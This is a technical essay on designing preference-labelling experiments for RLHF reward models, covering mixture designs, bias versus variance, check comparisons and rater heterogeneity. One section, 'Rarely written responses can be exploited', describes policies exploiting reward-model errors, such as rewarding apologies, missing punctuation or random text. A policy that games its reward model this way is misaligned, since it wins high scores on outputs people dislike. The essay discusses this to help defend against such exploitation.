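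In practice, the true utilities are unknown, so the method has to work in rounds. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm repeatedly chooses the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated utility difference|.

The value is negative once the winner is clear. They also give a more complex algorithm with a guarantee on the number of labels, and compare its main term with a lower limit for any method that must get every winner right. The comparison is tighter when raters have weaker preferences, with a constant of about 1.2 if no utility difference exceeds 2, but about 19 if differences reach 5. The algorithm also has raters label all the selected pairs again to obtain a valid guarantee for the final reward model, because the earlier answers influenced which pairs it selected.

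In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to turn HH responses into features and trained only a linear reward on top. They chose pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their simpler algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection, D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated differences. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

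They then had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two larger reward models as judges. On average, their algorithm did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation tested a practical version of the more complex algorithm on 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs had utility differences of about 0.045 to 0.09, so raters would choose the better response only 51% to 52% of the time. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm identified the better response with confidence in more pairs than the alternatives did. Uncertainty sampling did badly because the hard pairs were all alike in one respect, so labelling them revealed little about the easy pairs.

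A developer probably shouldn't buy thousands of labels to settle near ties, because choosing the worse of two responses whose utilities differ by 0.05 loses only 0.05. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by trying to learn which policy gets more reward and ignoring uncertainty between policies of similar value. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses well, because a model that only finds the best of three may still rank the other two wrongly. Ranking them correctly is useful if the reward model will later have to choose between mediocre responses. But if the policy writes neither of those two, policy weighting would save the labels needed to rank them.

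Predicting winners correctly is also not enough to train a policy, because the policy depends on the size of the reward differences. With τ = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 400. Two reward models could therefore agree on every winner and still produce very different policies. Only the ranking matters when picking the best of eight responses, so Zhao and Jun's objective fits that use better. They leave open how better winner prediction affects the final policy.

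### The policy changes during training

One reason to average broadly is that training is meant to change the policy. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time, and its true utility is 2 higher than that of everything else. With τ = 0.4, the best policy writes it 60% of the time. A design weighted by the starting policy would give little weight to prediction errors on this kind of response, even though it will become the most common.

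The probabilities need not move steadily towards their final values either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model starts out twice as likely to write a second-best response as the best one. As training moves probability away from worthless responses, the average reward rises, but the probability of the best response falls sharply before it recovers. For the policy to get and stay within ε of the highest reward, this probability must first fall to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), which is about 10⁻¹¹ for ε = 0.0001. If a developer weighted new comparisons by the policy at that stage, the best response would have almost no influence on the design.

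Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how the policy's movement away from the starting model affects the reward model. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly will fit best where it has the most data, which is usually around the starting model's responses. As the policy moves, those responses become less relevant, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model to the existing labels during training, with more weight on pairs the current policy is likely to write.

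On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, their full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Only part of this gain seems to come from the new weights, because the method also changes the penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with just the new penalty, and 71.7% with the full method. The weights also varied little. To keep them stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, so even a millionfold difference in probability changed a pair's weight by less than 2%.

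Strong reweighting is unreliable because a few pairs can dominate the fit. It also cannot make up for missing data if the labelled pairs include almost none of the responses that the policy later produces. A developer can collect some of that data in advance by using a broad design or, if labels can be bought in several batches, collect it once the policy starts producing those responses.

### Rarely written responses can be exploited

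Policy weighting gives little weight to responses the policy almost never writes. The loss formula justifies this only when errors are small. Suppose the best policy gives a bad response a probability of 0.001, and the reward model overrates it by 4. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.016. But an error of 4 multiplies the odds of the response by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the trained policy writes it 75% of the time. The true loss is 2.3, more than 140 times the estimate.

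Errors this large are most likely where there are few labels. If a thousand bad responses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error should be about 3.2. The policy can exploit even one such response. The upper bound of Han and colleagues doesn't rule this out for small budgets, because it applies only once there are enough labels to make the errors small.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a simple case of this problem.

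The reward model in this 2026 paper had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologising. A mixture design that treated apologies as an ingredient would include some responses made up largely of apologies, and raters could show that they disliked them. A design weighted by a starting policy that rarely apologises might never include such responses.

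Large reward models have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

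Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data in each round, always as the losing response in a pair. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the improved reward models could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit them. The new pairs needed no human labels, because they assumed that an ordinary response was better than a successful attack. For obviously bad responses, this method is much cheaper than a broad design with human raters.

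A mixture design varies only the proportions of explanation, examples and caveats, so it would not have found missing punctuation or random text anyway. Averaging over the whole simplex protects only against poor predictions for responses with unusual proportions, such as those that are mostly caveats.

### Combining broad and policy-based weights

A developer may also reuse the labels for purposes not yet planned. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the penalty is weak, a policy trained for one set of weights concentrates on the responses that are best under those weights, so when the weights change it does worse than a system that waits until deployment to choose. This result concerns trained policies, but a similar problem affects labels. Comparisons chosen for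 a policy that writes long, cautious answers may be little help in predicting which short answers people want from a voice assistant.

The planner doesn't have to choose one kind of weighting. The moment matrix can combine them:

W = (1 − λ)W_π + λW_simplex,

where λ is the share of weight given to the whole simplex. The criterion tr(M⁻¹W) is then the same weighted average of the two separate criteria, and the usual search algorithms still work. In the two-ingredient example, a policy that used B only 10% of the time was enough to produce a design that covered B at a modest cost.

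A prior over utilities makes the choice of weights less arbitrary. For each set of coefficients drawn from the prior, the planner can calculate the best policy, find its moment matrix W_π, and average tr(M⁻¹W_π) over the draws. Responses then count more if they could plausibly become common. Lindner and colleagues similarly draw possible reward functions and look for questions that distinguish between the best policies under each. Computing a moment matrix for every draw is easy with 128 draws and a few ingredients. As labels narrow the range of plausible utilities, the weights become more targeted.

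This average still relies on the approximation for small errors, so putting some weight on the whole simplex still helps protect against exploitation. How much weight is useful depends largely on τ. The response that started at 1% and had a utility advantage of 2 rose to 60% with τ = 0.4, but would reach only 2.7% with τ = 2. Developers can therefore rely more on the starting model's current probabilities if they plan to keep the policy close to that model, but they need broader coverage if they plan to train with a weak penalty.

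## What happens when the assumed utility formula has the wrong shape?

Whichever responses a planner averages over, tr(M⁻¹W) measures only variance, the error that comes from having finitely many noisy labels. The criterion takes for granted that some set of coefficients makes the utility formula exactly right. If no set does, the predictions also have a bias, which is the gap between the true utilities and the ones the formula would settle on with unlimited labels. For each blend,

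expected squared error = variance + bias².

An I-optimal design controls only the variance of the predictions, not the bias from a wrongly shaped formula. Doubling the number of labels halves the variance, but more labels on the same comparisons leave the bias unchanged, because it depends on the formula and on which blends the raters compare.

A prior over the coefficients doesn't protect against a wrong formula, because every draw from the prior goes into that same formula. Lin, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Expected Weighted D-optimal Designs for Experiments with Mixed Factors*, call their designs robust because they still perform well when the planner guesses the coefficients badly, but this doesn't protect against a missing term. Becerra and Goos explicitly assume that the planner knows the form of the model, and they leave model uncertainty, and the biased predictions it can cause, to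 future research.

### Pure ingredients and even blends

Mao and Du explain why their design for pretraining data mostly uses proportions of 0, one half and 1. Pure mixtures identify the first-order effects, while an even blend of two ingredients is informative about their interaction. The product xᵢxⱼ reaches its maximum of 1/4 at the even blend, so an interaction stands out most clearly from the noise there. The coefficient follows from three utilities:

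βᵢⱼ = 4U(even blend of i and j) − 2U(pure i) − 2U(pure j).

With 17 pretraining domains, there are 17 pure mixtures and 136 even two-way blends. The second-order Scheffé model has one coefficient for each of these 153 points, so it can fit any values at them exactly. Repeating runs at these points can show how noisy the measurements are, but not whether the formula has the wrong shape.

Two kinds of effect are zero at all 153 points. A three-way product, xᵢxⱼxₖ, is zero wherever one of its ingredients is missing. An uneven interaction, xᵢxⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ), is zero for pure ingredients and for even blends, where xᵢ = xⱼ.

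The sports drink sweetener example shows how large the error can be when a model omits a three-way effect. Suppose the example's special-cubic model is correct, and a planner fits a second-order model to the three pure sweeteners and the three 50:50 blends. Even with noiseless data, the fitted model would predict its highest score, 15.9, for a blend of 50% glycine, 34% saccharin and 16% enhancer, but that blend's true score is 11.0. The best blend is 61% glycine and 39% saccharin, which scores 15.4.

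### A term that no label can detect

The two-ingredient example has the same weakness. Its raters compare pure A, pure B and the half-and-half blend. Now add an uneven interaction to the true utility:

U(x) = θ₁x + θ₂x(1 − x) + c·x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

If A is the share of examples in an answer and B the share of explanation, a positive c means that readers prefer an explanation with a few examples to many examples with little explanation. The new term is zero at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, so it doesn't affect any choice the raters make, and their data would be the same on average whether c was 0 or 10.

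The fitted second-order model misses the whole term. Its average over the line is zero, so the average squared bias is c² times

∫ x²(1 − x)²(1 − 2x)² dx = 1/30 − 4/140 = 1/210.

With N labels, the variance was 1.20/N, which equals the error from the extra term when N is about 251/c². With c = 1, the extra term therefore contributes as much error as the noise at about 251 labels, even though many planners would ignore it because it never changes a utility by as much as 0.1.

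With c = 10, the bias exceeds the variance by the third label. Suppose there are no other effects (θ₁ = θ₂ = 0). The fitted model predicts an even choice between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. Their true utilities are 0.94 and −0.94, so raters would choose the first about 87% of the time. With 300 labels, the model's 95% interval for that choice runs from about 46% to 54%, and more labels would only narrow it around the wrong value. A policy trained with τ = 0.5 on the true utilities would multiply the odds of the first response over the second by about 43, while one trained on the fitted reward would leave those odds unchanged.

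The example is a worst case because the missing term is zero for every response the raters compare. Real preferences may not be this bad a fit, but they probably won't be exactly second-order. Pretraining losses apparently weren't, since LightGBM did better on the smaller models.

### Box and Draper's argument

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, objected that most theory of experimental design considered only sampling error, as if the fitted formula were always right. They proposed assuming that the formula is always somewhat wrong and choosing the design that minimises the sum of average variance and average squared bias.

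Their simplest case is an experimenter who fits a straight line between x = −1 and x = 1 when the true curve is quadratic. Let s be the average squared distance of the measurements from the centre. For a symmetric design with n measurements, noise variance σ² and a quadratic coefficient φ, the average squared error is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3s)) + φ²[(s − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The first part, variance, shrinks as s grows, so an experimenter who trusts the straight line should measure as far out as possible. The second part, bias, is smallest at s = 1/3, the value for measurements spread evenly over the interval. Moving from half the measurements at each end (s = 1) to s = 1/3 raises the variance by 50% and cuts the squared bias to a sixth.

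The best compromise depends on how large the curvature is compared with the noise, which the experimenter doesn't know. Box and Draper worked out the best root-mean-square distance, √s, for several cases.

| Share of the error | Best √s |
|---|---|
| Variance only | As large as possible |
| Variance four times the squared bias | 0.72 |
| Variance equal to the squared bias | 0.62 |
| Bias only | 0.58 |

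Even when variance is four times the squared bias, the best design is much closer to the one for bias alone than to the one for variance alone, so an experimenter who had to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance.

That conclusion rests partly on their assumption that a sensible experimenter picks a formula and a region for which bias and variance are about equal, which they admitted is imprecise. They also let measurements lie outside the region of interest, which makes the variance-only design look especially extreme. The contrast is milder on a simplex because no blend lies beyond a pure ingredient. However, a reward modelling budget can run to thousands of labels, and bias makes up a larger share of the error as the number of labels grows.

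Box and Draper also proved a general result about fitting a polynomial of degree d₁ by least squares when the true curve is a polynomial of higher degree d₂. The average squared bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of powers and products of the inputs), up to order d₁ + d₂, match those of an even spread over the region. An experimenter who knew nothing about the curve and cared only about bias would therefore spread the measurements evenly. Box and Draper thought such complete ignorance unrealistic, because most real curves are smooth and the lower-order terms matter most.

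Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, puts the I-optimal design at one end of a scale and the uniform design at the other. The designs in between minimise

(1 − ν) × variance + ν × worst-case squared bias,

where ν runs from 0 to 1. He proves that each of them has the lowest variance available for its level of worst-case bias, so a planner who can state how much bias is tolerable can read off the design.

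For a straight line measured at up to 40 settings, his formulas give the uniform design a variance 48% higher than that of the I-optimal design, but a worst-case squared bias only 1/20 as large. The bias figure overstates the uniform design's advantage because it allows for a true curve with narrow spikes exactly where the I-optimal design takes its measurements, and preferences between similar blends are unlikely to change that sharply. With 400 settings, the same formulas would make the uniform design's worst-case squared bias 1/200 as large.

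### From measurements to choices

These results concern measured responses. In a choice experiment, a wrong utility formula also gives the wrong p for some pairs, so the planner misjudges both the likely outcomes of those comparisons and how informative they are. Adewale and Wiens (2009), in *Robust designs for misspecified logistic models*, developed design criteria for logistic regression that account for bias as well as sampling error. Adewale's thesis (2006), *Robust Integer-Valued Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, covers both a wrong formula for the predictor (here, utility) and a wrong link between predictor and probability. Adewale evaluates designs by the average mean squared error of their predictions.

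Wiens's handbook chapter *Robustness of Design* (2015) describes another approach, from Woods and colleagues (2006). They listed several plausible formulas, link functions and sets of coefficients, then looked for a design that does well on average across the list. They scored designs by the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant, so this is a compromise version of D-optimality.

The logit model for pairs is a logistic regression on the feature difference d, without an intercept, so these methods should also apply to it. But the planner would have to describe the possible errors in terms of utility, because an error that is the same for both blends in a pair cancels out.

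### Check comparisons

The most efficient protection is to assign a few labels to comparisons that the design would otherwise omit. In the two-ingredient example, suppose 10% of the labels go to comparing x = 0.25 with x = 0.75 and the planner divides the rest optimally. The average variance under the second-order model rises by only 8%, because the new comparison still provides some information about θ₁.

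Of 300 labels, 30 go to the check and cost about $39 at $1.30 each. If θ₁ and θ₂ are zero, the model predicts the votes will split about 15 to 15. With c = 10, they would split about 26 to 4. A planner who rejects the formula when either side gets at least 21 of the 30 votes would catch this error about 99% of the time and wrongly reject a correct formula about 4% of the time.

Smaller errors are harder to detect. With c = 3, raters prefer the first blend only 64% of the time, and the same test detects the error about three times in ten. The average squared bias is still more than ten times the variance, so passing the test with 30 labels is weak evidence that the formula is adequate.

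A comparison can reveal a missing effect only if the effect differs between the two blends. The term x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)² is zero for both pure ingredients and the half-and-half blend. It has the same value at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, so it cancels when raters compare those two blends. Comparing the 0.25 blend with pure B would expose it. Measuring responses directly would avoid this cancellation.

Box and Draper recommended adding repeated runs at the centre of a design whose other points are all equally far from it. The difference between the average result at the centre and the average elsewhere measures the sum of the curvatures, so upward curvature in one factor can hide downward curvature in another. A blend of all ten ingredients of a text would likewise test the sum of 120 three-way effects, so it could miss large effects with opposite signs.

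With three ingredients, testing one extra blend helps a lot in detecting a formula with the wrong shape. In the sweetener example, the second-order model predicts that an equal blend of all three would beat pure glycine 98% of the time. Under the true model, it would win about 6% of the time, so a handful of tasters would make the error obvious.

An unrestricted search can also produce a design that happens to check the formula's shape. The best such design for indifferent raters replaces the half-and-half blend with two different blends, so its three win rates can be inconsistent with a second-order formula. In the original design they can't, because with only three blends, two of the utility differences always sum to the third. With 300 labels, a test for this inconsistency would detect c = 10 about four times in five but c = 3 only about one time in seven, so a comparison chosen specifically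 as a check is better.

If the main aim is to test the formula, the best design is again an even spread. Wiens's 2015 chapter reports his earlier result that this uniform design maximises the test's chance of detecting whichever error of a given size is hardest to detect. In *Robustness of design for the testing of lack of fit* (2010), Wiens constructs designs for testing and estimation with yes-or-no responses.

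### Averaging over several formulas

A planner can choose a design that works reasonably well for several formulas instead of testing one. Mao and Du average the logarithm of the I-criterion over the first-order and second-order Scheffé models, with equal weight. With logarithms, a 10% increase in variance counts the same under either model.

This offers protection only if the right formula is on the list. Neither of their two models contains three-way or uneven interactions, and they acknowledge that a second-order model may be too restrictive if higher-order interactions or thresholds dominate. Thresholds are easy to imagine in text. For example, the first warning in an answer might matter a great deal and the second hardly at all.

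Adding a cubic formula to the list changes the design. In the two-ingredient example, suppose the planner adds a check comparison, 0.25 against 0.75, to the original three and minimizes the average of the logarithms of the second-order and cubic criteria. The check comparison then gets about 35% of the labels. The variance is 36% above the minimum if the planner later uses the second-order formula, and 6% above it if the planner needs the cubic one.

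With ten ingredients, the special-cubic model has 120 more coefficients than the second-order model and still leaves out uneven interactions. A planner might include only the extra terms that seem plausible, such as those involving caveats, but then the protection depends on having guessed the right terms.

### Spreading out the blends

A space-filling design covers the simplex evenly and doesn't rely on a list of alternative formulas. It still needs a formula to turn the choices into predictions, but the fitted formula will be a good approximation across the whole region, not just at a few points.

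How much this increases the average variance depends on how the planner pairs the blends. If raters are nearly indifferent and compare blends drawn at random from the simplex, the information matrix per label is half the centred moment matrix, so the average variance is 2r/N, where r is the number of coefficients. In the two-ingredient example that is 4/N, more than three times the variance of the designed comparisons. Pairing each blend with the one half the line's length away (0.1 with 0.6, for example) covers the line just as evenly and reduces the variance to 2.40/N.

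The table compares these two options with the original design and with a cubic formula. The last three columns give the average squared error with 300 labels, multiplied by 1,000.

| Comparisons | Formula fitted | Variance | Squared bias | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the half-and-half blend | Second-order | 1.20/N | c²/210 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 47 |
| Random pairs | Second-order | 4.00/N | c²/700 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 26 |
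| Blends half a line apart | Second-order | 2.40/N | c²/611 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 23 |
| Original three, plus 0.25 against 0.75 | Cubic | 2.52/N | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The lowest average squared bias any second-order formula can have is c²/700, which random pairs achieve. Pairs of blends half a line apart come close, with 40% less variance. The cubic formula starts to predict better than the original design once c is about 1, but it has roughly twice the variance if the extra term turns out to be unnecessary. It does so well here because the true utility is exactly cubic, and its comparisons would miss the symmetric term that cancels between 0.25 and 0.75.

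Wiens's chapter describes a milder way to make a design robust, which is simple and nearly optimal: spread its repeated points into nearby clusters. In his example of 20 measurements for an approximately cubic curve, the design keeps the two ends and spreads the interior measurements over five neighbouring settings on each side.

AI responses would provide some of this spread without planning. If a developer asks for responses that are 50% examples and gets anything from 40% to 60%, the measured proportions already vary around 50%. That would still leave gaps around 25% and 75%, so the developer would have to request some blends near those proportions.

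### Refining the formula in rounds

When labels arrive in weekly batches, the planner doesn't need to start with a large formula. The first batch can combine a second-order design with a few check comparisons. If the checks match the predictions, later batches can improve the precision. If they don't, the next batch can be used to estimate the missing terms, and the first batch remains useful. Box and Draper wanted a first design to form the core of a larger one if the formula proved inadequate. Mao and Du also suggest sequential designs but have not yet tried them.

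Wiens's chapter describes a more automatic method that Sinha and Wiens proposed in 2002. After each batch, they smooth the differences between observed and predicted responses to estimate the shape of the error. They then choose the next measurements to minimise the estimated sum of variance and squared bias. With choice data, this would take many more observations, because a single vote gives very little information about how far a prediction is off.

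Collecting comparisons in rounds doesn't help if every batch relies on the same wrong formula. In the example with c = 10, all blends would look equally good after the first batch. The planner would recompute the best design for indifferent raters, get the same three comparisons, and never show anyone a blend with 25% of A.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study this problem for Bayesian experimental design in general. Inputs chosen to be informative differ from those the model will be used on, and a wrong model makes the resulting errors larger. They therefore want training inputs to be representative as well as informative. López-Fidalgo and Wiens (2022), in *Robust active learning with binary responses*, select cases at random with carefully chosen probabilities and weight the labels to correct for those probabilities, which also offers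 some protection against mislabelling. For reward modelling, the simplest equivalent is to reserve part of each batch for randomly chosen comparisons of the current policy's responses, and to check the fitted model's predictions against the raters' labels for them before computing the next design.

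## Do human raters choose as a single logit model predicts?

Even with the right utility formula, the logit model may not describe how people choose. It assumes that all raters share the same utilities, that every pair of responses is equally noisy, that errors in different labels are unrelated, and that each response has one value, so preferences can't form a cycle. An I-optimal design depends on these assumptions because its information matrix comes from the logit model. When one of them fails, more labels may not help, and the fitted utilities can depend on which pairs the raters saw.

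### Raters with different tastes

Suppose raters compare three responses to a question about a medical symptom: a detailed answer, a brief answer and a refusal. The raters fall into two groups, each with its own utilities, and choices within each group follow a logit model exactly.

| Group | Detailed answer | Brief answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

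The majority strongly dislikes refusals and slightly prefers detail. The minority likes the brief answer best and would rather see a refusal than a detailed answer. Across both groups, the detailed answer beats the brief one 55% of the time and the refusal 75% of the time, while the brief answer beats the refusal 84% of the time. A developer who ignores the groups and fits one logit model to a very large number of labels gets one of these results:

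| Pairs that raters compare | Fitted advantage of detailed over brief | Predicted win rate of detailed over brief |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed against brief | +0.19 | 55% |
| All three pairs, equally often | 0.00 | 50% |
| Each answer against the refusal | −0.56 | 36% |

The majority almost always rejects the refusal, whichever answer it is compared with. Comparisons with the refusal therefore provide little information about which answer the majority prefers, so the minority's preferences determine the result. With τ = 0.5, a policy trained on the first row would multiply the odds of the detailed answer over the brief one by about 1.4, and a policy trained on the last row would divide them by about 3.

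The pairs in the last row follow the same pattern as the uncentred I-optimal design in the earlier three-ingredient example, which compared A and B only with the reference, C. If all raters had the same utilities, the estimated difference between A and B would only be less precise under that design, but with two groups of raters the estimated order of A and B can be wrong.

Tastes seem to differ even for fruit cocktails. Becerra and Goos cite two analyses of the 1997 tasting that cast doubt on shared preferences, and they leave designs for varied tastes to future work. For AI responses, *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares pools of raters using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The pools disagree a great deal about individual comparisons, but their labels produce similar rankings of a handful of models. A reward model learns from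 the individual comparisons, so the similar rankings give little reassurance about training one.

Few datasets would let a developer check for this. According to *Whose Gold?*, no two people in PRISM rate the same item, and HelpSteer2, another public dataset, omits annotator identities. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the usual way of fitting a reward model also drops the rater's identity, so the fitted model describes an average rater who may not match any actual person. It cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reach only 75.9%.

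### Unequal noise

Raters can share the same tastes and still differ in how carefully they judge. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability β, which multiplies the utility difference in the logit formula. The information in a label becomes

β²p(1 − p)dd',

where p now depends on β too. On a near tie, a rater with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the utilities differ by 3, however, the more reliable rater provides only about a fifth as much, because that rater picks the favourite 99.8% of the time. A planner who knows the raters' reliabilities should therefore give them different pairs, with the closest ones going to the most reliable people. Liu and colleagues note, however, that many methods for choosing raters assume a rater is equally reliable on every kind of prompt.

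Noise can also vary between pairs, and a logit model can measure utility only relative to the noise. A utility difference of 2 normally gives the better response an 88% chance of winning. If two long responses are so hard to compare that the noise doubles, the chance falls to 73%, and the fitted difference is 1 instead of 2. With τ = 0.5, this error makes training multiply the better response's odds by about 7 instead of about 55.

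*Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) works out how unequal noise changes a D-optimal design. It uses a probit model, which has normally distributed errors. Each attribute of an option has its own random error, and the errors for an attribute cancel if the two options are identical on it, so the noise variance in a comparison is proportional to the number of attributes that differ.

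If raters are indifferent and all pairs are equally noisy, pairs that differ in every attribute are D-optimal. If errors cancel on the attributes that two responses share, pairs that differ in just one attribute do equally well, because each comparison covers only one attribute but measures it more precisely, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

Two blends usually differ in all their proportions, so this way of counting differences doesn't work for mixtures. But noise might grow with the distance between blends. In the two-ingredient example, if the noise variance is proportional to that distance, the best share of labels for A against B falls from 37% to 32%. Keeping the share at 37% would raise the average variance by only 0.3%, so this kind of unequal noise would not be a serious problem for the design, though it could still distort the fitted utilities.

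### Do efficient designs make choices harder?

A design can make raters' choices noisier. Huber and Zwerina recommended utility balance, which means pairing options of nearly equal value, but people find those pairs the hardest to decide between.

The cocktail designs that Becerra and Goos computed are not very balanced. A typical split is about 78% to 22%, and the I-optimal pairs tend to be somewhat less balanced than the D-optimal ones. In the sweetener example, both designs were well balanced when the planner was fairly sure of people's tastes, and became less balanced as uncertainty grew.

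Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the size of the differences between options. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient. This held regardless of the number of attributes, and after the researchers accounted for differences in taste.

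*Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) reviews similar results. In a 2005 experiment, a utility-balanced design led to more random answers than a standard or a random design, although the estimated preferences were about the same. A 2011 comparison found that efficient designs still gave lower standard errors. The researchers suspected that standard designs are easier to answer because they contain more pairs in which one option is better in every way.

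Ribeiro and colleagues also ran their own test, with choices about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas. They used 32 or 33 designs for each topic and about 50 people per design, and checked whether a fixed set of weights could explain all of a person's choices without error. More people passed this check when the options differed in more attributes, even after allowing for how often random answers would pass. However, a person can pass without judging carefully, for example by always picking the cheapest option.

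A difficult design can also fail because people take such shortcuts. Flynn, Bilger and colleagues (2016), in *Are Efficient Designs Used in Discrete Choice Experiments Too Difficult*, gave the same people two designs about end-of-life care. In the more efficient design, most people did not trade one attribute against another. A third of those people did trade attributes in the less efficient design, so their earlier answers had not shown their real preferences.

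By contrast, *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* reports that an efficient design led people to take more shortcuts, especially those who could not read, but still collected more reliable information overall. The design's advantage disappeared when people's preferences were far from the assumed ones.

In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences*, Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues (2017) asked 2,002 people in the UK to choose between lives of different lengths in different states of health, using three designs of 120 pairs each. The first design assumed people were indifferent between the options and gave mostly sensible results, with worse health problems getting lower values. The second used estimates from an earlier study and should have been more precise, but its results were less orderly, possibly because its pairs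 were harder to choose between. As a compromise, the researchers set the length of each life in the third design so that about 70% of people would choose one option and 30% the other. This design's results were orderly and statistically significant, although only 400 people answered it, half as many as each of the others.

That 70-30 split is close to the typical pair in the cocktail designs, so an I-optimal mixture design may be less exposed to this problem than one that aims for utility balance. But near a tie, information falls with the square of the noise, so a design that halves the prediction variance loses its whole advantage if it makes raters 41% noisier. These experiments used short descriptions of products and policies, which take less time to read than two full AI responses. A planner could measure the effect on rater noise by having raters judge some pairs twice.

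### Errors that labels share

Collecting more labels averages out independent errors but not shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that labels shift with the rater's state, whereas the usual view treats disagreement as noise around one stable preference. If tiredness makes raters favour shorter answers, their labels are all biased the same way, and a majority vote among tired raters gives the wrong target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using each rater's inconsistency to judge whether labels reflect real preferences.

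Shared errors are most expensive when a few people do most of the labelling. Suppose each rater labels m similar pairs, and the errors of any two labels by the same rater have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent errors. With ρ = 0.02, the eight choices per person in the 1997 tasting raise the variance by 14%. If 20 professional raters label 100 pairs each, the variance triples, and their 2,000 labels are worth about 670 independent ones. A planner who treats them as 2,000 will be far too confident in the fitted utilities.

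The remedy is partly in how the planner assigns the pairs. If one rater judges all the comparisons of examples with caveats and another judges all the comparisons of explanation with examples, the planner can't separate the difference between the two people from the difference between the ingredients. Louviere et al., in an article in the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, warn of such "version effects". For example, people shown more high prices can appear more sensitive to price. Each rater and each weekly batch should therefore cover a varied sample of the whole design. Repeating a few comparisons every week would show whether the raters' standards had changed.

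### Preferences that go round in a circle

If each response has a single utility, someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people can break this rule when different attributes decide different comparisons. A rater might choose the more accurate of two answers when the gap in accuracy is large, and the more readable one otherwise.

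A circle can also appear when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. If their preferences are strong, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about two-thirds of the time. A logit model fitted to all three pairs gives the responses equal utilities and predicts a tie for each pair. If the design leaves out the comparison between A and C, the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually wins about 33% of the time.

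*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a language model's repeated choices can form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A statistical model that combines several consistent orderings predicts these choices better than one that uses a single ordering. The choices came from AI systems, so we can't infer from them how common circles are among human raters. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative to the logit model that can represent circles directly. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single utility, and uses the two lists to calculate a score for preferring A over B. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign.

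A design can reveal circular preferences only if its comparisons form a circle, as those in the original two-ingredient design do. Under a single logit model, that design's three win rates must be consistent with one another whatever the utility formula. If they contradict one another by more than chance allows, the choice model is wrong, and changing the formula won't help.

With 100 labels on each pair, a test would almost certainly detect the circle described above. The two groups in the medical example produce a milder contradiction, which the same test would detect about 45% of the time with 300 labels in total and about 90% of the time with 1,000.

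### Richer choice models and their cost

Other models relax each of these assumptions. A latent-class model divides raters into a few groups and gives each group its own coefficients. A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary continuously from person to person, usually following a normal distribution. A probit model can allow errors that are larger for some pairs or correlated between options.

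These models need many more labels. The earlier rule of 100 labels per coefficient gives 500 labels for a second-order model with three ingredients, or $650 at $1.30 each. Suppose a fifth of raters have different tastes from the rest, and the planner wants to estimate both groups' utilities equally well. The smaller group then has to supply 500 labels. If it supplies a fifth of all labels, the total is 2,500, or $3,250. With ten ingredients, the total is 27,000 labels, or about $35,000. These figures assume that the planner knows which group each rater belongs to, and inferring it from the choices takes more labels.

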